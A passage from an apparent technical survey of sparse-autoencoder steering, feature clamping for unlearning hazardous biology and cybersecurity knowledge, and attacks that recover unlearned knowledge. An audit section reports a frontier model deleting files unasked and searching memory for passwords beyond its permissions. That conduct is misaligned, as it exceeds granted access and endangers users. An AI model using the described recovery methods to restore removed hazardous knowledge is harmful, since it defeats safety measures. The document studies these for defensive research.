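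Within that range, strengthening some features reduced social bias as intended. The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions covering nine kinds of social bias. Adding a feature labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" at strength 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy. Adding a neutrality feature lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy.

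Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Sample replies in Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) suggest what may have happened. The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added a note about nursing being a historically female profession. At strength 12, it ignored the nurse and rambled about men in elementary teaching. The feature seems to make gender a more prominent subject rather than make the model fair.

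A label describes the texts that activate a feature, but it may not describe what happens when someone adds that feature. Shi and colleagues make the related point that a network may not use a feature even if the feature's description is accurate.

Political questions showed the clearest mismatch between a feature's label and its effect. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, as expected. It also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased that share by only 3.9 points.

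This problem may not be specific to steering, because prompts had similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues told the model it generally opposed abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they told it it generally supported abortion rights. Opinions on the two issues often go together in the text that models learn from, which could explain both results. That wouldn't explain why more strongly worded prompts had a much smaller side effect, or why the immigration feature had so little effect.

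All these results come from multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, so small differences could be noise. With 29 features and many measures, a few surprising effects would also turn up by chance, though probably not effects of 20 points.

### Predicting which features will steer well

If labels are unreliable, developers need another way to choose features, preferably without testing thousands of them. The directions in an SAE's dictionary are available before any steering, and two groups of experiments in 2026 tested whether their geometry can guide that choice.

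*Look Before You Steer* examines how strongly a feature must be added to have an effect. For each of 75 to 300 refusal-related features in each of several models, the researchers looked for the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 points. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature was, measured as its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbors in the dictionary.

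Crowded features tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.51 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, but only about −0.2 at the two layers tested in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared at a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, where steering often made the text incoherent. In Qwen3-8B, geometry predicted whether a feature could be steered at all but not how much strength it needed.

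These correlations could help a developer decide which features to try first, but not what strength to use. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in required strength, partly because the researchers tried only a few strengths and most features needed 2, 3 or 5. Their refusal detector also missed more than 40% of refusals, which probably weakened the correlations.

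A feature that is easy to steer may also have large side effects. Crowded features need less strength, and the proposed reason is that adding one also strengthens its neighbors, some of which also promote refusal. *Look Before You Steer* doesn't measure the neighbors' other effects.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan added each of 300 features per model at a fixed strength and counted how many other features changed at a later layer. In GPT-2-small, crowded features tended to change more of the others, with a rank correlation of 0.47. A developer who picked features in that model because they were crowded would tend to pick the ones with the most side effects.

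In newer models, other measures predicted spillover better than crowding did. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor was how strongly a feature's direction directly changes the scores of output words. Duan combined several such measures to pick 25 Llama features likely to be clean and 25 likely to be messy, then tested both groups on new text. For the same amount of effect on the output, the clean group disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, though its effects were no more consistent from one text to another. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was only about 4%. Screening features this way seems useful, but the rule has to be refitted for each model and dictionary.

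### Steering only when a feature is already active

Strengthening even a well-chosen feature is unnecessary on most inputs, and strengthening a refusal feature does only harm when the request is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed steering only when a classifier flags a prompt as risky. A newer method uses the same features that it strengthens to determine when to steer.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from guessing when a question has no answer. Their main tests used LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They built 20,000 unanswerable questions from an existing dataset, for instance by pairing a question with the wrong image or asking about an object that isn't there, and added 5,000 answerable ones. They kept only the examples that the unedited model handled correctly, then looked for SAE features more active when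 it abstained ("abstention features") and features more active when it answered ("commitment features").

The edit combines amplification and subtraction:

h' = h + g × a × (v_A − v_C)

Here v_A is the sum of the directions of the three best abstention features, each scaled to length one, and v_C is the same for the three best commitment features. The number a is the maximum strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the question:

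g = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(u − t)/s))

The value u is the average strength of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt. The threshold t is halfway between the average u on abstentions and the average u on answers in the collected examples, and s is a quarter of the distance between those averages. Therefore (u − t)/s is 2 for a typical unanswerable question and −2 for a typical answerable one, which gives gates of 0.88 and 0.12.

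Suppose the gate used only the strongest abstention feature at layer 24, whose activation averaged 19.87 on abstentions and 4.53 on answers. The threshold would be 12.2, and a question that activated the feature at 16 would get about 73% of the full edit.

The model computes the gate once per question. The edit applies to every token of the prompt, including image tokens, but not to the reply. It adds about 1% to the running time.

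Hasanov and colleagues used separate validation questions to decide whether to strengthen abstention, weaken commitment or do both, and whether to use the gate. The best setting in every main experiment did both and used the gate. The table gives results on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images, each with "Unanswerable" as one of the options. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is also how AxBench combines its grades.

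| Method | Answerable: correct (%) | Unanswerable: abstained (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Prompt telling the model to abstain when necessary | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
| Rejecting answers that the model itself doubts | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Steering without an SAE | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| Gated SAE steering | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |

Gated steering raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 17 points and lowered performance on answerable ones by 6 points. This was a far better tradeoff than with the prompt, which made the model abstain on nearly every question. The sparse features may have contributed little to this result, because steering without an SAE scored within half a point of the gated method on the harmonic mean.

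The gate also limits the method to questions that the model already partly recognizes as unanswerable, since g stays low when the abstention features don't fire. Results on a second benchmark, MM-UPD, are consistent with this. MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with a broken version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first and abstains on the second. When the question in the broken version didn't match the image, steering raised the score from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best of any method. When the only problem was that the correct answer was missing from the options, steering raised the score from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting answers that the model had given a low probability reached 41.3%. The features may have little to detect in these cases because the image and the question still make sense together.

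When the options didn't fit the question, the abstention prompt scored 50.5%, steering scored 45.5%, and the two together scored 55.5%. On text-only mathematics problems, gated steering raised Qwen3.5-2B's abstention rate on unanswerable problems from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by only two points. It gave no such benefit on MuSiQue, where a model has to combine several facts before it can tell that the answer is missing, whereas the gate reads the features before the model starts to reason.

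### Steering in audits of frontier models

Developers also strengthen features to find out why a model misbehaves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the destructive action, then steered the model as it continued each session many times. They used an earlier version of the model that took such actions more often.

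Of the many candidate directions tested, three kinds had reliable effects. Directions for careful personas, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", and for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, although a developer choosing by label might well have expected them to make the model safer.

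Without steering, positive-emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think in similar sessions. This makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of pushing the model into an unnatural state. However, the card reports each effect as the difference between adding a direction and subtracting it, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from adding and how much from subtracting.

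Anthropic also found that strengthening an undesired feature can reduce the undesired behavior. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys that it wasn't supposed to have. Subtracting a feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, and the model pursued its task by ordinary means. Adding the same feature also reduced the searching, but the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Counting password searches alone would miss this difference between the two edits.

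In some other sessions, adding a moderate amount of such a feature increased the bad behavior, and refusal took over only at higher strengths. Unlike the inverted directions that Torop and colleagues reported, these features had effects that reversed as their strength increased. A developer who tested only one strength could misjudge what the feature does.

Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden act and disapproval of it, so that low strength makes the act more salient and high strength makes the disapproval lead to refusal. Consistent with this, the emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code feature were negative, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", but the similarity was weak, with a cosine of 0.13. The detailed results also come from a single session, so the explanation is still tentative.

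Anthropic came close to using steering in a released product in June 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that the company announced it would use methods such as steering vectors and altered prompts to make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping with frontier AI development in a narrow set of cases, without telling users. After strong objections, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 (2026) refers to the hidden safeguards as a prior version.

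## Clamping biology features to remove knowledge

Developers may want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping everything else. Removing knowledge is a harder test of clamping than refusal, because a model that gives no answer may still contain the information. Farrell and colleagues tried to remove such knowledge in October 2024 by clamping biology-related SAE features in two small Google chat models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B.

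### Finding questions the model can answer

The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology. Gemma 2B answered 44% correctly, and guessing would give 25%, so many of its correct answers could have been luck. They therefore put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly every time. This left 172 questions for Gemma 2B. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) reports that 522 passed for Gemma 2 2B.

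This filter removes questions the model answers correctly by luck, but not those it can answer from patterns in the options. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and "All of the above" is usually correct when it appears. On 39 of the 172 questions, Gemma 2B chose the right option in all 24 orders even when given only the options. Nearly a quarter of these questions may therefore measure something other than knowledge of biology.

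Farrell and colleagues measured side effects with MMLU questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging, filtered in the same way, and with the increase in loss over 50,000 tokens of web text. None of these tests covered harmless biology.

### One feature at increasing strength

The researchers' main example is feature 9163, from the middle of Gemma 2B's 18 layers, which fires on text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, whose correct answer is A. Wherever the feature fired, they clamped it to a fixed value, trying values from 0 to −200.

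| Clamp value | Model's answer | Added loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, with probability above 0.99 | Very small |
| −5 | Almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely | Very small |
| −18 to −20 | C, with probability above 0.99 | Very small |
| Beyond −20 | Roughly constant | Rises by several orders of magnitude, though still low |

Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any value down to −30, so a range of strengths changed the answer to this question with few measured side effects.

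The clamp made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orders. The model was not guessing, although five correct answers is about what guessing would produce. In the original order, its confidence in C with the clamp was as high as its confidence in A had been without it, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge should not be confident in any answer. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying a model's knowledge and replacing it with something false, and they say it is unclear which is easier or more desirable.

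### Removing a feature or adding its opposite

On a token where the feature has strength 4, a clamp to −20 shifts the activation by 24 units. The first 4 remove the feature, and the other 20 push the activation the opposite way. Since clamping to zero had no noticeable effect on the bat question, removal alone can't explain the new answer. The added opposing vector changed it, so the edit works more like subtracting a vector whenever the feature is active.

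Clamping a feature to zero probably fails because the model can reach the answer without it. The information may also be in other features, later layers, or the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture. Even negative clamps seem to leave the knowledge in place. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) recovered 90 of 91 suppressed WMDP-Bio answers while the clamp was active, without reactivating the clamped features.

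Farrell and colleagues tested whether the injected vector works just by disrupting the model. They still used the biology features to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen features. On Gemma 2 2B, the random directions caused much less forgetting than the biology directions and more loss on web text. On Gemma 2B, they caused as much forgetting.

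It is hard to say why the models differed, because they were tested differently. The Gemma 2 2B test used layer 3 and features that fired often on hazardous text, while the Gemma 2B test used layer 9 and features selected because clamping them caused no errors on unrelated questions.

Another test on Gemma 2B suggests that the timing of an intervention matters more than its direction in that model. When the researchers clamped randomly chosen features that fired on the bat question, some had no effect and others changed the answer but had large side effects. Random directions worked well only when the biology features determined when to apply them. The biology features there may mainly detect the topic, and almost any strong intervention may then be enough to spoil the answer.

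### Many features compared with fine-tuning

Clamping one feature affects only some questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 together. They discarded features that fired on more than about 1% of the tokens in Wikipedia text, then chose the remaining ones that fired most often on papers related to biological weapons. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared this method with RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text.

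Clamping and RMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by similar amounts. Clamping hurt performance more on the unrelated exam questions but seemed to increase loss on web text less. The smaller increase makes sense because a clamp changes activations only where its features fire, while RMU changes the weights that process every token.

The damage on exams may come partly from features related to the multiple-choice format. In a separate search on Gemma 2B, the researchers discarded features that caused too many errors on unrelated questions, in order to filter out such format-related features. They also found that 3% to 5% of candidate features greatly increased loss without improving unlearning.

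RMU's low scores don't prove that knowledge is gone either. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. Farrell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that either SAEs or the way researchers intervene on them would have to improve a lot to match fine-tuning.

### Deciding when to clamp

In March 2025, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues published the main reply, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. The original clamp was already conditional, but they made the condition stricter and changed what happens when it is met.

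They first selected features that fired often on hazardous biology but very rarely on safe biology. "Clamp Prime" sets five such features to −300 whenever they exceed a threshold slightly above zero. "Refusal Clamp" monitors ten features. If any exceeds 0.05, it sets a different feature, labeled as refusal-related, to −500.

The table gives each method's best result on base Gemma 2 2B, using all the WMDP-Bio questions. The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps on MMLU subjects by the share it loses on WMDP-Bio, so a perfect edit would score 1.

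| Edit | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU subjects (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, but it lost 3.6 points on MMLU, while RMU lost none. Its combined score was only 0.016 higher than RMU's, and a developer who cared more about general ability would prefer RMU. The comparison also slightly favored clamping because RMU's training used Wikipedia text as its example of safe material. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that this may have taught the model to treat all biology as dangerous.

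Refusal Clamp pushes the refusal feature in the negative direction and, despite its name, doesn't produce refusals. The edited model wrote gibberish when the researchers attacked it. This is consistent with the random-direction result on Gemma 2B, because in both cases the biology features detect the topic and an unrelated direction disrupts the answer.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested resistance to attack only briefly, with one method that searches for a string of text to add to a question. The attack failed against both RMU and Refusal Clamp, so they couldn't tell which was more robust. They take the failure against RMU as a sign that their attack was too weak, since stronger attacks had broken established unlearning methods. They also didn't test the chat version of the model.

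Muhamed and colleagues judge the whole prompt instead of each token. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, computes

ρ = (number of tokens on which any selected feature fires) ÷ (number of tokens in the prompt)

The method intervenes only if ρ, the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active, is higher than for 95% of a set of ordinary texts. If that threshold were 20%, a 40-token prompt with 10 such tokens would trigger the intervention, because ρ would be 25%. The method then clamps all the selected features to a large negative value on every token, including tokens where they were inactive.

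They compared this with the original clamp and RMU on the 522 filtered questions for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Each row gives the setting that caused the most forgetting while keeping average MMLU accuracy at 99% or more.

| Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | Unrelated MMLU questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100 | 100 |
| Original clamp | 59.2 | 99.0 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 |

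Much of the improvement comes from deciding when to clamp. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped their own features without judging the whole prompt, strong clamps still removed the answers but also lowered MMLU accuracy. However, the unrelated questions again covered only history, geography, computer science and aging, so a gate that blocked every biology question, harmful or not, could do just as well on this test.

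By September 2026, researchers had extended this approach to work without clamping. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a linear classifier on SAE features to detect when a model is about to use forbidden knowledge, and then replace the answer with "I don't know". This reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to 0% in two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and lowered their MMLU scores by 0.5 and 1.4 points.

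A score of 0% is below chance because the model answered "I don't know", which is never one of the options. The score shows that the classifier flagged every question, but it doesn't show that the model forgot anything. The unedited models had scored only about 32%, so they had little of this knowledge to begin with. Some false alarms came from features for phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the hazardous training examples. The classifier had therefore partly learned to detect a writing style.

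### Writing the suppression into the weights

All these edits happen while the model runs, so they can't protect a model whose weights are public. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead fine-tunes the model to suppress the selected features on hazardous text. Other terms in the training objective keep activations on ordinary biology close to their original values and preserve fluent writing. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with fluency scored on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

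| Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | School and college biology (%) | All MMLU subjects (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |

RMU lowered the model's overall MMLU score by less than two points but its score on ordinary biology by nine, a loss that tests on unrelated questions would miss. CRISP lowered the biology score by less than three points. Both methods made the model's writing on biology and related topics much less fluent.

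CRISP pushes feature strengths toward zero without making them negative, yet accuracy falls close to chance. This is consistent with the earlier failure of clamping to zero, because CRISP works on several layers at once and fine-tuning can change much more than the features targeted in the training objective. Ashuach and colleagues leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

A control with random directions suggests that much of the effect of training a model to suppress features can be general damage. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) trained LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by repeatedly filling in masked tokens, to shrink its activations along 64 directions at each of three layers. The directions came from SAE features associated with hazardous cybersecurity text, random SAE features, or random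 vectors.

| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Random vectors | 32.4 | 62.2 |
| Random SAE features | 30.2 | 61.7 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.8 | 60.3 |

Random vectors produced about two thirds of the drop in cybersecurity accuracy that the selected features did, and the selected features lowered MMLU accuracy more. When Seo and Kim asked the edited models to write out answers to 100 cybersecurity questions, about 90% of the replies were empty, whether the edit used the selected features or random vectors. The multiple-choice scores didn't show this because the scoring only compares the probabilities of the listed options. At weaker settings, most replies were not empty, but accuracy fell by only one or two points, and random vectors lowered it about as much as the selected features.

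The published scores can't be used to rank these methods, because they come from different models, question sets and measures of harm. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against pooling such results and recommends comparing where each method makes its change and what information triggers it.

### Narrower targets

Privacy law may require removing facts about one person, which is harder than removing a whole field such as virology. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tried to make three small models forget particular fictional authors while remembering others. Subtracting ordinary SAE features damaged the models' knowledge of both groups. The five best features per author were only about 1.9 times as active on that author's texts as on background text.

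They attribute part of the problem to how SAEs are trained: training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations, and one author accounts for very little of the variation in them. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three largest background directions carried about 329 times as much variance as the three largest directions left in the author data after that background was removed.

Zehavi and colleagues' remedy is to train the SAE to give similar features to different texts about the same author and different features to background text. This raised the activity ratio from 1.9 to 24.5 and made the edit competitive with RMU. The edit still only filters activations while the model runs, and they state that the knowledge remains in the weights.

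## Unlearning and the recovery of what was unlearned

A clamp blocks knowledge while the model runs, whereas unlearning by fine-tuning changes the weights and could in principle remove the knowledge. A low test score doesn't show whether knowledge is lost or only blocked, and anyone who has the weights can try to undo a block.

Researchers test whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it by trying to bring the knowledge back without teaching it again. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) counts unlearning as a failure if any method recovers much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or if the accuracy returns after training on text that has little to do with the hazardous subject. Knowledge that returns under those conditions must have been in the model already.

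### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. RMU fine-tunes one copy of a model and keeps the original for comparison. It uses a "forget set" of hazardous text, such as research papers related to biological weapons, and a "retain set" of ordinary Wikipedia articles.

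Before training starts, the developer chooses a layer and draws a random vector u of length one, which stays the same throughout. Each training step then does three things:

1. It runs hazardous text through the model and measures how far the activations at the chosen layer are from c·u, where c is a large number.
2. It runs ordinary text through both copies and measures how far apart their activations are.
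3. It adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two distances.

With h' for an activation in the model being trained and h for the same activation in the original, the two loss terms are

forget loss = average of ‖h' − c·u‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h' − h‖² over ordinary text

and the total is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how much weight ordinary text gets.

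Neither term in RMU's loss refers to any particular fact. The forget loss rewards the model for producing a large, meaningless vector whenever the text looks hazardous, so this "removal" works by adding something. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that pushing activations toward a random vector lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also found that RMU works less well at middle and later layers, and it addresses this by making c, the length of the target vector, proportional to the length of the original activation.

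An earlier version of the method, called CUT, used a meaningful vector. Li and colleagues subtracted the activation for "You are an expert at bioterrorism" from the activation for "You are a novice at bioterrorism", and did the same for other topics. They then trained the model so that its activations on hazardous text would match the original activations plus this vector. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant of RMU that also adds a vector to the original activation, but a random one.

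In theory, replacing an activation is a much stronger edit than adding to it. Suppose two hazardous texts have activations (3, 4) and (3, −2), and c·u is (20, 0).

| Edit | (3, 4) becomes | (3, −2) becomes | After projecting out u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with c·u | (20, 0) | (20, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Add c·u | (23, 4) | (23, −2) | (0, 4) and (0, −2) |

If RMU reached its target exactly, all hazardous text would produce the same activation at that layer, and projecting out u would recover nothing. If training only added c·u to the original activations, projection would recover everything except their component along u. The loss function is designed to produce the first result, but only experiments can show which one occurs.

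RMU looks very effective on ordinary tests. Łucki and colleagues found that the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, had an accuracy of 29.9% on WMDP-Bio, down from 64.4%. Its MMLU score fell by only one point, to 57.1%.

Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge from CUT models. Linear classifiers did only slightly better than chance at reading the answers from the activations. GCG, the automated attack that adds text to a prompt, got hazardous answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the CUT version after 2,500. The researchers concluded that CUT did more than hide the information, although the GCG test used only one prompt from biology and one from cybersecurity. CUT also caused large drops on the virology and computer security sections of MMLU, which cover subjects close to those it targeted.

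### Projecting out what RMU added

Łucki and colleagues build on a 2024 analysis by Arditi and Chughtai, who compared activations in the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version. On hazardous prompts, the RMU model's activation vectors suddenly became much longer at the layer RMU had targeted, as if the model were adding noise to the residual stream. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the direction of this noise from the average difference between the two models' activations and projected it out, the same operation that disables refusal.

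Projection mostly restored coherence. Prompts that had produced a stray word and a string of blank lines now got fluent replies. Projection also recovered about 71% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on biology questions and about 45% of the accuracy it had removed on cybersecurity questions.

The rest did not come back, and some of the fluent replies still lacked the knowledge. When asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the original model named one, but the RMU model after projection answered that none is known. One possible reason is that RMU changes what certain neurons write to the residual stream. If a neuron that used to contribute knowledge now writes noise, deleting the noise doesn't restore its old contribution. Early tests of this idea were inconclusive.

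Łucki and colleagues then estimated a separate direction for each layer. Projecting these out raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score, and left MMLU unchanged. They reported 54.2% on WMDP-Bio for the single-direction version. So the biology answers that had seemed lost were probably still in the model, and one direction had been an incomplete estimate of what RMU added. The trained model is much closer to the second row of the table than the first.

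Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate this kind of recovery, because a model can choose the right letter without being able to explain the answer. In a small sample of replies from an RMU version of Llama-3-8B, only about 40% of the answers that became correct after projection came with reasoning that supported them.

### Prompts, retraining and compression

Łucki and colleagues tried several other ways to recover the unlearned knowledge on Zephyr-7B and compared RMU with two methods that train on a model's answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the hazardous answers less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training, teaches the model to prefer a refusal. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25 and the original model scored 64.4.

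| Recovery test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Automatically optimized prompts | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Projecting out directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

RMU was the most resistant method to attempts to read answers from intermediate layers, but the least resistant in the next four tests. NPO was the most resistant in those four, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that it removes knowledge more deeply. However, NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, so some of its resistance may reflect a generally weaker model. General damage can't be the whole explanation, because DPO lowered MMLU even more and was less resistant than NPO.

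Five hazardous examples could in theory teach the model something, so Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on text without the hazardous knowledge. Ten such examples raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for DPO and 52.7% for NPO, and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three models fully recovered. Ten unrelated passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so this is strong evidence that all three methods had left the knowledge in the weights.

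*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with loosely related text. Training on public medical articles led an unlearned model to give harmful information about biological weapons, and training on general facts about the Harry Potter books led another to reproduce passages word for word. The second result is more convincing evidence that the model still held what it was meant to forget. Medical articles might teach some relevant biology, but general facts about a book don't contain its exact wording.

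RMU appears much more robust when tested with ordinary prompts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families by translating questions, rewriting them as poems or conversations, replacing technical terms and putting irrelevant text in front. None of these changes had much effect on RMU. But with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), irrelevant Hindi text raised accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. With that text added, linear classifiers could also decode the answers from ELM's activations.

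Models unlearned with four of the eight methods resisted the prompts but also scored lower than the original models on a short version of MMLU. Jang and colleagues suggest that this general loss of ability may explain some of the robustness. The RMU model kept its general ability, but only about 40% of its replies to the hazardous questions were in the right format. About 40% of those were correct, which is well above guessing and a hint, even in this test, that some knowledge remained.

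Compression can undo unlearning without anyone trying to attack the model. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, so that it needs less memory. Unlearning tends to change the weights only slightly, so rounding can erase those changes and bring back the knowledge that was unlearned.

A version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned facts about fictional authors gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.99. Unlearning with RMU reduced this to 0.07, compared with 0.10 for a model that had never seen those facts. Rounding the unlearned model's weights to 8 bits left the probability at 0.08, but rounding them to 4 bits raised it to 0.65, and setting the smallest 20% of the weights to zero raised it to 0.96. A developer who tests only the full-precision model could therefore approve it and then release a compressed version that has regained the knowledge.

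### Why a method can pass one test and fail another

RMU depends on the model detecting hazardous text and then adding noise. The recovery tests differ in which of these steps they interfere with, if either.

Rephrasing a question usually leaves its subject recognizable, so the model still adds the noise. Reading answers from intermediate layers fails because the noise obscures them. Projection removes the noise after the model adds it, and a little fine-tuning probably trains the model to stop adding it. Łucki and colleagues could also disrupt the mechanism by removing 0.9% of the weights.

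The noise can also make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. GCG uses the model's gradients to improve a prompt step by step, and Łucki and colleagues warn that noise in the residual stream disrupts these gradients, so the attack can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. Their version of the attack, which aimed to stop the model from recognizing the hazardous subject, raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9%. RMU therefore withstood GCG in the original tests partly because the attack was too weak.

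About 90% of ELM's answers were in the right format, so it doesn't rely on making the model incoherent, but it has a different weakness. The Hindi text may have kept the model from recognizing the subject, though Jang and colleagues did not determine the cause.

A single successful recovery therefore proves that the knowledge was still there, while a failed attempt rules out only one way of reaching it. Clamping SAE features likewise looked effective on exam questions until researchers searched for ways around it.

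### One direction across five languages

Projection restored all the accuracy lost to RMU, whose loss function pushes activations toward a fixed vector, but only part of the accuracy lost to NPO and DPO, which train on answers. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* that a single direction, the same across languages, can undo much of the unlearning from methods that train on answers.

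In one study, researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about 200 fictional authors, then used DPO to make the models unlearn two of them by training the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about those two. They varied the language of teaching, unlearning and questioning among English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Another model judged whether each answer had the same meaning as the correct one. After learning the facts in English, Qwen scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the two authors it was meant to unlearn. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 90 points.

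Unlearning facts in one language sometimes lowered a model's score in another, even when the model could rarely answer correctly in the first. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. This seems to happen because the model represents a question in largely the same way in any language but has trouble expressing the answer in some of them. A model taught in English, for instance, scored 61 points higher on German questions when Xiang and colleagues told it to answer in English.

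The activations were consistent with this explanation. Unlearning changed the early and middle layers very little and mostly affected later layers, where the model prepares its output. Xiang and colleagues therefore suspected that unlearning suppresses the answer after the model has retrieved it.

To test this, they made the model unlearn a different set of authors and measured the average change in its activations on English questions. Subtracting that change from the original unlearned model's activations recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Subtracting it also restored answers in the other four languages, especially Chinese. Random vectors of the same size brought much smaller and less consistent gains, which suggests that some of the recovery comes from disturbing the suppression.

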